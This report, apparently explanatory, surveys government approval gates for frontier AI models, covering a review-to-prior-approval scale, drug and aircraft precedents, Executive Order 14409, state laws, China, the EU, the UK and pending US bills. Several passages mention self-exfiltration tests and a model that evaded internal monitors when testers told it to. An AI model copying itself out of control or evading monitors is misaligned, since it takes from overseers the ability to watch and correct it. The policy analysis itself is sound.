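# Government approval gates for releasing, changing and restarting frontier AI models

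## What a government approval gate for AI is

A government approval gate is a legal rule that bars the developer of a powerful AI model from taking a certain step, such as releasing or substantially changing the model, until a public authority agrees. The proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for such a system in the United States, defines approval regulation by two features: a firm cannot legally sell (or sometimes even develop) a product without a regulator's explicit consent, and the regulator bases its decision on experiments on that product. The US regulates new drugs and new aircraft designs this way, but not AI models. Developers may submit models for testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, but *Check Before Launch*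 (Sexton, August 2026) points out that they can withdraw at any time.

### From notification to prior approval

An authority can have a good deal less power than a gate gives it. Five arrangements, from weakest to strongest:

| Arrangement | What the developer owes | What the authority can do | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | A notice that it is training or releasing a model | Read it and prepare | The release goes ahead |
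| Registration | An entry on an official list, with set details | Insist on a complete entry | The release goes ahead once the entry is complete |
| Review | Access to the model | Test it and give advice | The release goes ahead |
| Veto | Usually access, sometimes a waiting period | Block the release or reverse it | The release goes ahead |
| Prior approval | An application with evidence | Grant, refuse or attach conditions | The release stays unlawful |

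The last column matters most. Under a veto, the authority has to find a problem in time, whereas under prior approval the developer has to make the case for going ahead. Delay under prior approval therefore hurts the developer rather than the public, unless the law treats the authority's missed deadline as consent.

*Certified Safe* plays down this difference, calling a regulator that can order recalls "an approval regulator in all but name." That is nearly right for aircraft, since a grounded plane stays on the ground. It is much less right for a model whose weights, the learned numbers that make it up, have leaked, because a veto then comes too late to block anything. Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on public websites. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives this as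 an example of how fast models spread.

A scheme's official label is a poor guide to where it sits on the scale. People who hold certain dangerous pathogens in the US must "register" with the government, but must also undergo security risk assessments and inspections, and Anderljung and colleagues class the scheme with approvals. The American arrangement for AI is also ambiguous. It is formally a voluntary review, in which officials may get access to a model for up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). But Sexton thinks the government already has a standing veto in practice, since it used export controls in June 2026 to suspend an Anthropic model.

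Prior approval usually takes the legal form of a licence, which can cover a company or a particular activity. If a company releases ten models, a single company licence might cover them all, while licensing each release would require ten decisions. People who call for "licensing" often don't say which kind they want.

### Where a gate could stand

A frontier model takes many months to make, and it starts to matter well before its public release. The developer first settles on a design and a budget of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training will use. In pretraining, which uses most of that budget, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of data. Fine-tuning then adapts what it has learned to a job, such as answering questions helpfully. Engineers can save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at any point in this process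 and test it.

After training, the developer looks for dangerous capabilities and tries to break the model's safeguards. OpenAI spent more than six months on this work before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Staff may already be using the model inside the company before release. The developer can release the model as a chatbot, offer an interface through which other firms build products, or publish the weights. It then keeps changing the model by fine-tuning it again, connecting it to new tools, and adding or loosening safeguards.

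So a gate could stand before training, at a checkpoint, before internal use, before release, before a substantial modification, or before a restart if someone has halted the model. *Certified Safe* divides the whole process into phases and has an imaginary Federal AI Administration close each of them with a gate:

- While the project is still an idea, the firm reports how much compute it plans to use. Small projects drop out here.
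- Before training, the firm applies for an authorization. It must describe the model, forecast what the model will be able to do at successive checkpoints, and show that its safeguards and data centers are secure enough for those abilities.
- During training, the firm and the regulator draw up a list of requirements and a set of experiments to test each one.
- After training, the firm runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. A model that passes gets a "deployment card" with the conditions under which the firm may offer it.
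- Once the model is in use, the firm has to keep up the safety and security measures that came with the card.

Most regulated industries have an approval gate only before sale. Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons why that may not be enough for AI. Thieves can steal a model before its release. Companies use models internally and try them on paid testers, which blurs the line between development and deployment. And developers may never sell some models, because they want them only for making something else, such as intellectual property.

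The release gate also comes before much of the evidence exists, because users discover some of a model's abilities and flaws only after release. Users found that asking a language model to reason step by step made it markedly better at solving problems. Years after OpenAI first deployed GPT-3, a user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. Before the Senate, Altman defended gradual release on the grounds that people have to use weak systems to learn what stronger ones will need. A gate for updates only partly solves this problem, because better prompts and tools can raise a model's abilities without changing its weights.

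### Co-signature

Once a gate covers changes as well as first releases, the developer no longer has sole control of its model. Under co-signature, a step needs the consent of both the developer and the authority, so either can block it.

If a release needs approval from both the developer and a government authority, the model stays unreleased when they disagree. Applying the same rule to corrections is harder. Suppose a developer discovers that a model already in use helps people break into computer networks, and retrains it to stop. If the retrained version also needs government approval, the faulty version keeps running while officials examine the repair, and stays in use if they reject it. The same rule would also let the authority refuse an update that quietly removes a safeguard, which is presumably why anyone would want it. A workable scheme therefore has to treat urgent repairs differently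 from other changes, or give someone the power to switch the model off during the review.

Aviation has a similar approval system, in which the state can both delay a correction and require one. The maker of a certified aircraft needs approval for significant design changes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can also order changes or ground the fleet, as it did with a Boeing 737 MAX variant in 2024.

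### The two errors

Any gate can fail by letting a dangerous model through or by holding back a safe one. A little arithmetic shows how they trade off. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence available, that a model is dangerous. Let *L* be the loss if the authority approves a dangerous model, and *B* the benefit that society forgoes if the authority refuses a safe one. Approval has an expected cost of *pL* and refusal one of (1 − *p*)*B*. Approval is the better choice only when

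*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

If the possible loss (*L*) is 99 times the benefit (*B*), the authority should approve only when the chance of danger is below one in a hundred. If the two are equal, the chance need only be below one half. Nobody can reliably estimate *L* or *B* for a frontier model, and much of the disagreement over gates is about the size of *L*. The formula is still useful because it shows that moving the threshold trades wrongful approvals against wrongful refusals, whereas better tests can reduce both.

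Regulators can also see the harm from a bad approval more easily than the harm from a bad refusal or a delay, because the victims of a bad approval can be identified, while people harmed by a refusal or delay mostly never learn what they missed. Sexton, who favors mandatory vetting, concedes that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can take years or even decades to act, and cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. A gate for AI may also delay safety work. Anderljung and colleagues, who broadly favor regulation, warn that heavy rules could burden research on making models reliable and so worsen the problem.

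An authority usually has more options than approving or refusing a release. It can limit the release to some users or require extra safeguards, which lowers *L* while keeping some of *B*.

### Drugs, reactors and aircraft

The best-known approval gate grew out of a mass poisoning. In the summer of 1937 Harold Watkins, a chemist at the S.E. Massengill Company, made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug against streptococcal infections. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the flavor, appearance and fragrance, but no one tested it for toxicity before Massengill sent 633 shipments around the country, mainly for children with strep throat. After doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths, an American Medical Association laboratory tested the drug, and the FDA assigned nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve it. More than 100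 people died, as *Certified Safe* recounts.

Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. This was a veto on the scale above, since a drug could go on sale if the FDA did not object within a short period. The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 turned it into prior approval and added a requirement to show that the drug works. They followed the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects, mostly outside the US. The veto had largely worked, because Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to clear thalidomide under the 1938 law. Congress strengthened the gate anyway, which could be read as learning from a near miss or as a sign of how much had depended on one stubborn official.

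Nuclear power needed government approval almost from the start. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required a license for private reactors, and for decades a builder needed one permission to construct a plant and another to operate it. The AI equivalent would be one gate before training and another before release.

Aircraft certification is the closest model for *Certified Safe*. A manufacturer brings the FAA a design, the two agree on tests, and prototypes go through them on the ground and in the air. If the results satisfy the FAA, it issues a type certificate, which covers the design rather than each plane. This is attractive for AI because a single set of weights can also serve millions of users. But the FAA knows fairly well what an airworthy plane has to withstand, and nobody has a comparable list for a frontier model. *Certified Safe* treats the difficulty of demonstrating safety as perhaps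 the most troubling obstacle to its plan.

### The 2023 Senate testimony

In 2023 some of the companies asked for a gate themselves. On May 16 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government set up a body to license all projects above a set level of capability, according to the rush transcript by Hendrix (2023), *Transcript*. The body could also revoke licenses. Models would have to pass specific tests before deployment, such as a test of whether they could copy themselves out of the developer's control, and independent experts would audit the results. Altman did not want these requirements to apply to the AI systems of the time, small companies or open-source projects.

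Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, wanted a safety review like the FDA's before any wide deployment, and an agency that could recall products afterwards. Senator Lindsey Graham instead compared AI to nuclear power plants, which can't be built without permission. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency, conceding only that some tools might "potentially" need a license.

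By September the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, had a bipartisan framework that included licenses for companies developing high-risk AI and an independent body to oversee them. Microsoft's president supported it in person and in written testimony (Smith (2023), in *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*). Smith told the senators that a developer could not make a model available "until you pass through that gate," a remark that Quartz (2023) reported next to a comparison with driving licenses. KUOW, a Seattle radio station, quoted him making another comparison, to the FAA certifying a new Boeing before an airline can buy it. The two comparisons describe different schemes, because a driving license certifies the driver rather than the machine, as a type certificate does.

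Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, accepted licensing for AI services in high-risk sectors, according to the official hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025). But he called uncontrollable general AI "science fiction" and argued that no country controls a chokepoint in AI development.

Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of 2023, but Congress did not enact the framework. By May 2025 Altman was telling a Senate hearing that he wanted regulation that "does not slow us down," as Fortune (2025) reported, and Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, counted Altman and Smith among the executives urging a hands-off approach. By September 2026 Altman was calling the government's voluntary review of OpenAI's Astra model a "productive process." The 2023 testimony shows that leading developers once thought a gate workable, or at least found it useful to say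 so. It is weak evidence that a gate would work, and established companies may favor a rule because newcomers would struggle to meet it.

### Reasons for and against

Supporters of a gate mainly argue that a developer collects most of the reward from a successful model, while the harm from a disaster would fall largely on other people. They add that a company that stops to test for another month loses ground to its competitors, and that developers know far more about their models than the public or the government does, so requiring evidence before release would bring out some of that knowledge. Opponents answer that agencies move slowly while models change every few months, that compliance costs protect big companies from small ones, and that a country that delays its own developers may let another country take the lead. They also doubt that today's tests can tell a safe model from a dangerous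 one. If the tests can't, the gate would delay releases without giving much protection. The power to approve can also be abused, for example by a regulator that comes to serve the companies it oversees or a White House that uses the gate against a company it dislikes.

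## Powers governments already hold over AI releases

Among the major AI powers, only China makes developers get government approval before they offer a chatbot to the public. The US government examines frontier models before release if their developers agree, and no American state requires approval. The European Commission can act against models already on the market. Britain tests models but has no power over them.

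### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It followed Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. Most of the order concerns the government's own cyber defenses. Section 3 deals with frontier models and sets up a process with five steps:

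1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the development of a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model."
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on meets the threshold.
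4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners."
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can secure critical infrastructure.

The 30 days in the fourth step end when the trusted partners get the model, not at public release as press reports often say. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before everyone else does. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gives officials three days stays within the order's terms.

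The five steps amount to review on the scale from notification to prior approval, because none of them is a decision on whether the model may be released.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not meet the threshold on that account. There is a decent reason to keep the benchmark secret, since developers could train their models to do well or badly on a published test. But secrecy also prevents a company outside the process from working out whether its model meets the threshold. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* also interprets the order as giving the NSA director the final decision on each model, although the order's wording refers to determining the threshold.

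An earlier draft of the order gave the government a longer window of up to 90 days. Trump planned to sign the order in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, argues that the cut was probably good because 90 days is longer than a whole product cycle. Little else seems to have changed in the last days before signing, as the final text is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on May 22, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026).

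Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that it does not authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, which ended public access to them. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls this a "stark contradiction" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. That is a fair political criticism but not quite right legally, because the disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' authority under other laws, including export control. A developer that relied on the word "voluntary" therefore had less protection than it may have thought.

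Under Section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. If officials take too long or favor a competitor, the developer has to find another law to sue under. A real approval gate would almost certainly need an act of Congress, because no federal agency has statutory power to license AI models and the Supreme Court expects clear authorization for powers with such large economic effects.

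### The unpublished framework

The order left the details to a voluntary framework, which was due on August 1 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A White House official told Semafor that the agencies finished on time (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). On August 4 the White House briefed a selected group of companies, and *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that it had no plans to show the document to anyone else. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers.

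Even the companies in the room could not scan or photograph the final version, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), so they are working largely from memory. What the public knows comes from leaks, mostly in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026):

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither of those terms clearly.
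- It excludes open models, meaning those with published weights.
- During the 30-day review, the developer limits its own employees' access to the model, keeps it in a high-security environment and logs who uses it.
- Officials from various parts of the administration take part in the review, and no single office runs it.
- Companies do not have to report real-world incidents publicly when a model causes them before release.

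Excluding open models is hard to defend on safety grounds. Early access matters more for open models than for closed ones, because officials can still ask a company to switch off a closed model after release.

At the August briefing, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. That way, the government tests roughly what users will get. But it also finds any serious flaws after the launch date is set, when the developer has a strong incentive to patch them quickly and move on.

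### Releases since August

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, was an early test of the arrangement. It was the first model OpenAI released at the "Critical" level of cyber capability on the company's own scale. With suitable tools, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Altman confirmed to Axios that the administration had reviewed Astra. The process was voluntary, "But we of course did it," he said. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model went first to a limited set of organizations, and all paying ChatGPT users were to get it within days.

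It is unclear how much the review mattered. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the company's own tests and safeguards at some length but does not mention the government. Altman did not tell Axios what officials had tested or whether they had asked for changes. The overview discloses that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to, which a benchmark of cyber capabilities would not be designed to detect.

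Anthropic had more reason than most to cooperate. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, which describes how it brought back one of the two models under export controls, the company promised to work more closely with the government on pre-release testing. When Fable 5.1 came out, a speaker from Anthropic said the company had worked "very closely with the White House" on its rollouts, FedScoop reported.

Google's Gemini 4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 followed in the autumn. The order does not require the government or developers to disclose reviews, so outsiders cannot tell from these releases whether officials approved the models, asked for changes or never looked at them. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, might have provided some of this information, but the administration told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carry out the order, according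 to Wall Street Journal reporting that Gizmodo summarizes in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

The Center for American Progress argues that this amounts to a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. Its best evidence comes from June and July. Two weeks after the controls on Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, then waited for a go-ahead before releasing it widely. Law firms reached milder versions of this conclusion. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but notes how much official machinery it creates, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

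The evidence shows that a leading developer would take a large risk by refusing a White House request to wait, but "licensing" is too strong a word for this pressure. A drug company that applies to the FDA knows what it must submit, gets a decision, and can challenge a refusal in court. A developer asked to wait files no application and gets no formal decision it could challenge. Only a handful of firms face this pressure, and many companies with less advanced models will probably never hear from the government. How strong the pressure is depends on who is in office and how they feel about the firm.

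### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a report summarizing their risk assessments. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

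The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but no official has to read the report or agree with it before the model is released. A developer could publish a report that honestly describes an alarming model and release the model the same day.

New York came closer to restricting releases. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm." Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The developer would have judged the risk itself, so this was not an approval gate. But the act would have given the attorney general a weak and slow kind of veto by providing grounds to go to court over a release.

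Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. The amended version drops the ban and closely follows California's law. It requires developers to publish frameworks and reports, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee them. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's frontier AI law also leaves release decisions to the developer.

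### China's filing system

On paper, China has a registration system. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 15, 2023, apply to services that the public in China can use. If a service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity," its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice that phrase covers almost any public chatbot. The older filing rules that the measures refer to gave providers ten working days after launch to file.

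The CAC turned this into permission by creating a separate filing for generative models and expecting providers to complete it before they open to the public. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but kept it to invited users until August 31, when the first group of services got through. The process now works roughly like this:

1. The developer tests its own model against a government standard listing 31 risks, from subversion of state power to discrimination and breach of copyright. It needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones.
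2. The developer sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, together with information about its training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Provincial officials check the documents and question the model themselves. They can send the application back for more work.
4. The central CAC reviews the case and issues a filing number, which the provider must display.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had cleared 302 services by the end of 2024 and roughly 750 a year later. Apps that only call a model that already has a filing number go through a lighter local registration.

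A registration rule can become a prior approval rule without any change to its text. If a service can't open without a complete entry, and the authority decides when an entry is complete, the authority can block the service by never accepting its entry. Drafters who want only registration therefore need to state in the law exactly what makes an entry complete and what happens if officials don't respond.

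China's numbers are also evidence against the claim that a government can't process AI approvals at a useful speed. They are much weaker evidence on whether officials can judge a frontier model's most dangerous abilities. The standard mainly covers what a chatbot tells its users, which a few thousand questions can test tolerably well. It is harder to establish whether a model can break into a power company's network. The measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public.

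### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act lets a developer release a general-purpose model without approval. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk." The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model meets or will meet that threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model's weights. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks, normally by the time they release the model.

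The Commission's stronger powers come afterwards. It can demand documents and, if those aren't enough, evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. It may then open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, which can end in binding commitments. Under Article 93, it can ask the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

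Article 93 sets the loosest condition for the most drastic measure, withdrawal or recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate." The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after its evaluation has produced a "serious and substantiated concern." A developer would surely contest the "necessary and appropriate" wording in court.

The duties on developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The EU therefore now has a veto in the sense that it can reverse a release, though for published weights it can stop only the official download.

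### The United Kingdom

Britain has no law that lets the government stop the release of a frontier model. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with developers, and can advise them but not overrule them. In a speech on November 30, 2026, published by the Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The proposal gives no authority power over a release, though the independent checks could become an approval gate. A parliamentary committee asked for an AI bill in September, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter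 reported in December.

### The powers compared

The table includes American export controls because the government has already used them to take models away from the public, although Congress did not write them for that purpose.

| Authority | Trigger | Power to stop a release | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies under Executive Order 14409 | A developer volunteers a model that meets the classified cyber threshold | None | None under the order itself |
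| US Commerce Department, through export controls | Officials decide that foreign access threatens national security | Can restrict foreign access, which may force a developer to withdraw a model altogether | Appeal within the department; very limited review in court |
| State authorities in California, New York (from 2027) and Illinois | A large developer releases a frontier model | None | State courts, if the state brings a case |
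| Cyberspace Administration of China | A provider wants to offer a generative AI service to the public | Yes, by withholding the filing number | Administrative review or a lawsuit, in principle |
| European Commission | A general-purpose model breaks the AI Act or raises concern about systemic risk | None before release; can request restriction, withdrawal or recall afterwards, backed by fines | EU General Court, then the Court of Justice on points of law |
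| UK AI Security Institute | A developer agrees to testing | None | None needed, since it issues no binding decisions |

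## Choosing between review, veto and prior approval

American lawmakers and companies have proposed almost every option between advice and a full approval gate. The choice matters most when a test result is alarming but uncertain, so a hypothetical example of such a result helps to compare the options.

Suppose a developer wants to release a model in three weeks. In a trial, 20 biology graduates use a version without safeguards to plan how to grow a dangerous virus, while 20 others use only a search engine. Nine people with the model write a workable plan, compared with four without it. If the model were no help, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The developer expects the safeguards to block most such requests once the model is public. An outside evaluator is less sure and wants a bigger trial, which would take two months.

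### Review without a veto

In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that CAISI could not block a release, and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. After seeing the virus result, CAISI could advise the developer to wait. The developer would then have to explain how it was managing the remaining risk, but nobody would have to accept the explanation before the developer could release the model on schedule.

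The blueprint relies partly on lawsuits to make developers listen, since a company whose model caused severe harm would get no blanket protection from liability. Khan objects that OpenAI states this as a single principle and leaves lawmakers to turn it into a workable standard. Liability also adds no further deterrence once damages exceed what a company can pay, and a pandemic could cost far more than any company can.

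Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI bill also provides for review without a veto. A fair argument against going further is that the tests aren't good enough. Khan notes that there are no agreed methods for evaluating even cyber and biological capabilities, and no accepted way to measure loss of control. That is a good reason not to let one score decide a release, but a weaker reason to deny officials any power to require the two-month trial, since the trial is how they would get a better test.

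### Verification with an emergency veto

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a bipartisan U.S. House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The largest of these developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an independent verification organization. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these organizations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

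A verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions are adequate. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. If the verifier finds a weakness, the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The developer can release the model whatever the opinion, and may do so before there is one, because the reports follow their own calendar rather than the launch schedule. The Under Secretary can, however, order an extra assessment at any time.

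Section 8 of the act lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk." The Secretary can use this power before a release as well as after, which makes it a veto. A verifier who concludes that a model poses such a risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, calls the act "a visibility bill at heart" with a strong enforcement power attached, but the veto makes it a different kind of bill.

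The strength of the veto depends on the word "imminent." The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk," and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk therefore has to be present or impending, even if the disaster is not. On this reading, the virus trial might be enough. The search-engine group would strengthen the Secretary's case, because help with weapons counts only if it is not publicly available. But a court could well read the definition more strictly, since almost any existing risk is "present."

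The Secretary would probably start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. It could then ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A provisional order lapses after 45 days, or sooner if the developer gets a quick hearing. Even if the Secretary issued it just before the planned release, it might barely outlast the two-month trial. To be sure of keeping the model off the market until the results arrive, the Secretary would have to make a full written finding on the evidence already available and issue a final order. Final orders last 90 days, and the Secretary can renew them on a new finding.

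Section 8 would also limit the government, because it would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If Sexton is right that export controls already give the White House a standing veto, a developer might welcome a statutory one with deadlines and written reasons. But officials could avoid the limit by giving a different reason for the same restriction.

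The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the government has to do the verification itself until a private market for it exists, and must keep the authority to act even after that.

### A veto for an agency

Anthropic published its own plan eight days after OpenAI's. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for legal authority to "block or deter" releases that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, published an essay with the plan. Khan describes the essay as a proposal for FAA-style testing, in which the government can block or reverse a release that fails.

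The detailed framework is more hesitant. In it, Anthropic (2026) sets out a menu of enforcement options, most of which lawmakers could combine as they like. An agency would look for four violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

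The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. An optional safeguard would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

With that safeguard, the agency might be unable to act on the virus result under the fourth heading. The evaluator has doubts but has not found a significant risk, and the agency's scientists could not substitute their own judgment, even if they had run the better test. The third heading looks more promising, because an evaluator who needs two months and gets three weeks has arguably not had enough time. The agency would then be objecting that the evaluation was rushed, which is easier to prove than that the model is dangerous.

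The timing is also awkward because the fourth violation concerns models "as deployed," while the ban applies to "further" models. Under a literal reading, the penalty for a dangerous release is a delay to the next one, and the framework allows direct limits on the dangerous model only in extreme cases. A drafter who wanted the FAA-style power that Khan describes would have to write it more plainly.

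Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judges unsafe, according to Reuters reporting summarized in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would also give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. By mid-September, the senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government would hold. A company could challenge a decision in federal court, but a blocked model would presumably stay unreleased during the lawsuit unless the court suspended the decision.

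The latest House proposal, the SAFE AI Act, seems to set a higher bar. Its outline combines safety frameworks, outside checks and civil penalties with emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger," according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The virus result might be enough for "serious," even though luck alone would produce such a gap about 9% of the time. An unreleased model with untested safeguards is harder to describe as an "immediate" danger. The sponsors were still asking for comments in November, so the wording may change. Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the Homeland Security Department emergency powers, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*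 (2026).

### A veto through a court

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commerce Department would have to bring the case, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026).

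The virus trial would be weak evidence in court. Government lawyers could cite 13 successful plans among 40 people, but luck could explain that result, and the evaluator wants more data. The developer's lawyers could point to its safeguards, customers and launch date. The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, complains that the draft contains no matching instruction to consider the harm of not blocking the model. The judge would still consider that danger when deciding whether the risk was imminent, but a judge who thought the evidence fell just short would have no reason to weigh the danger again.

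A good argument for using a court is that judges don't answer to the White House. A company that had just been through the June 2026 export controls would have good reason to value that. Anthropic's June framework had listed court enforcement as an option, along with fast-tracked lawsuits and temporary orders for imminent risks. But it had also suggested licensing evaluators, whereas the draft lets them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

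The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Calvin thinks this would probably make it harder to block a model than it is under existing law. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the June framework into legislative language and did not include everything the company wants (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough." His reply does not answer the main criticism. The draft adopted one of the most cautious enforcement options in the June framework, and the framework had opposed overriding state laws without a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's own strongest measures.

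### Testing as a condition of release

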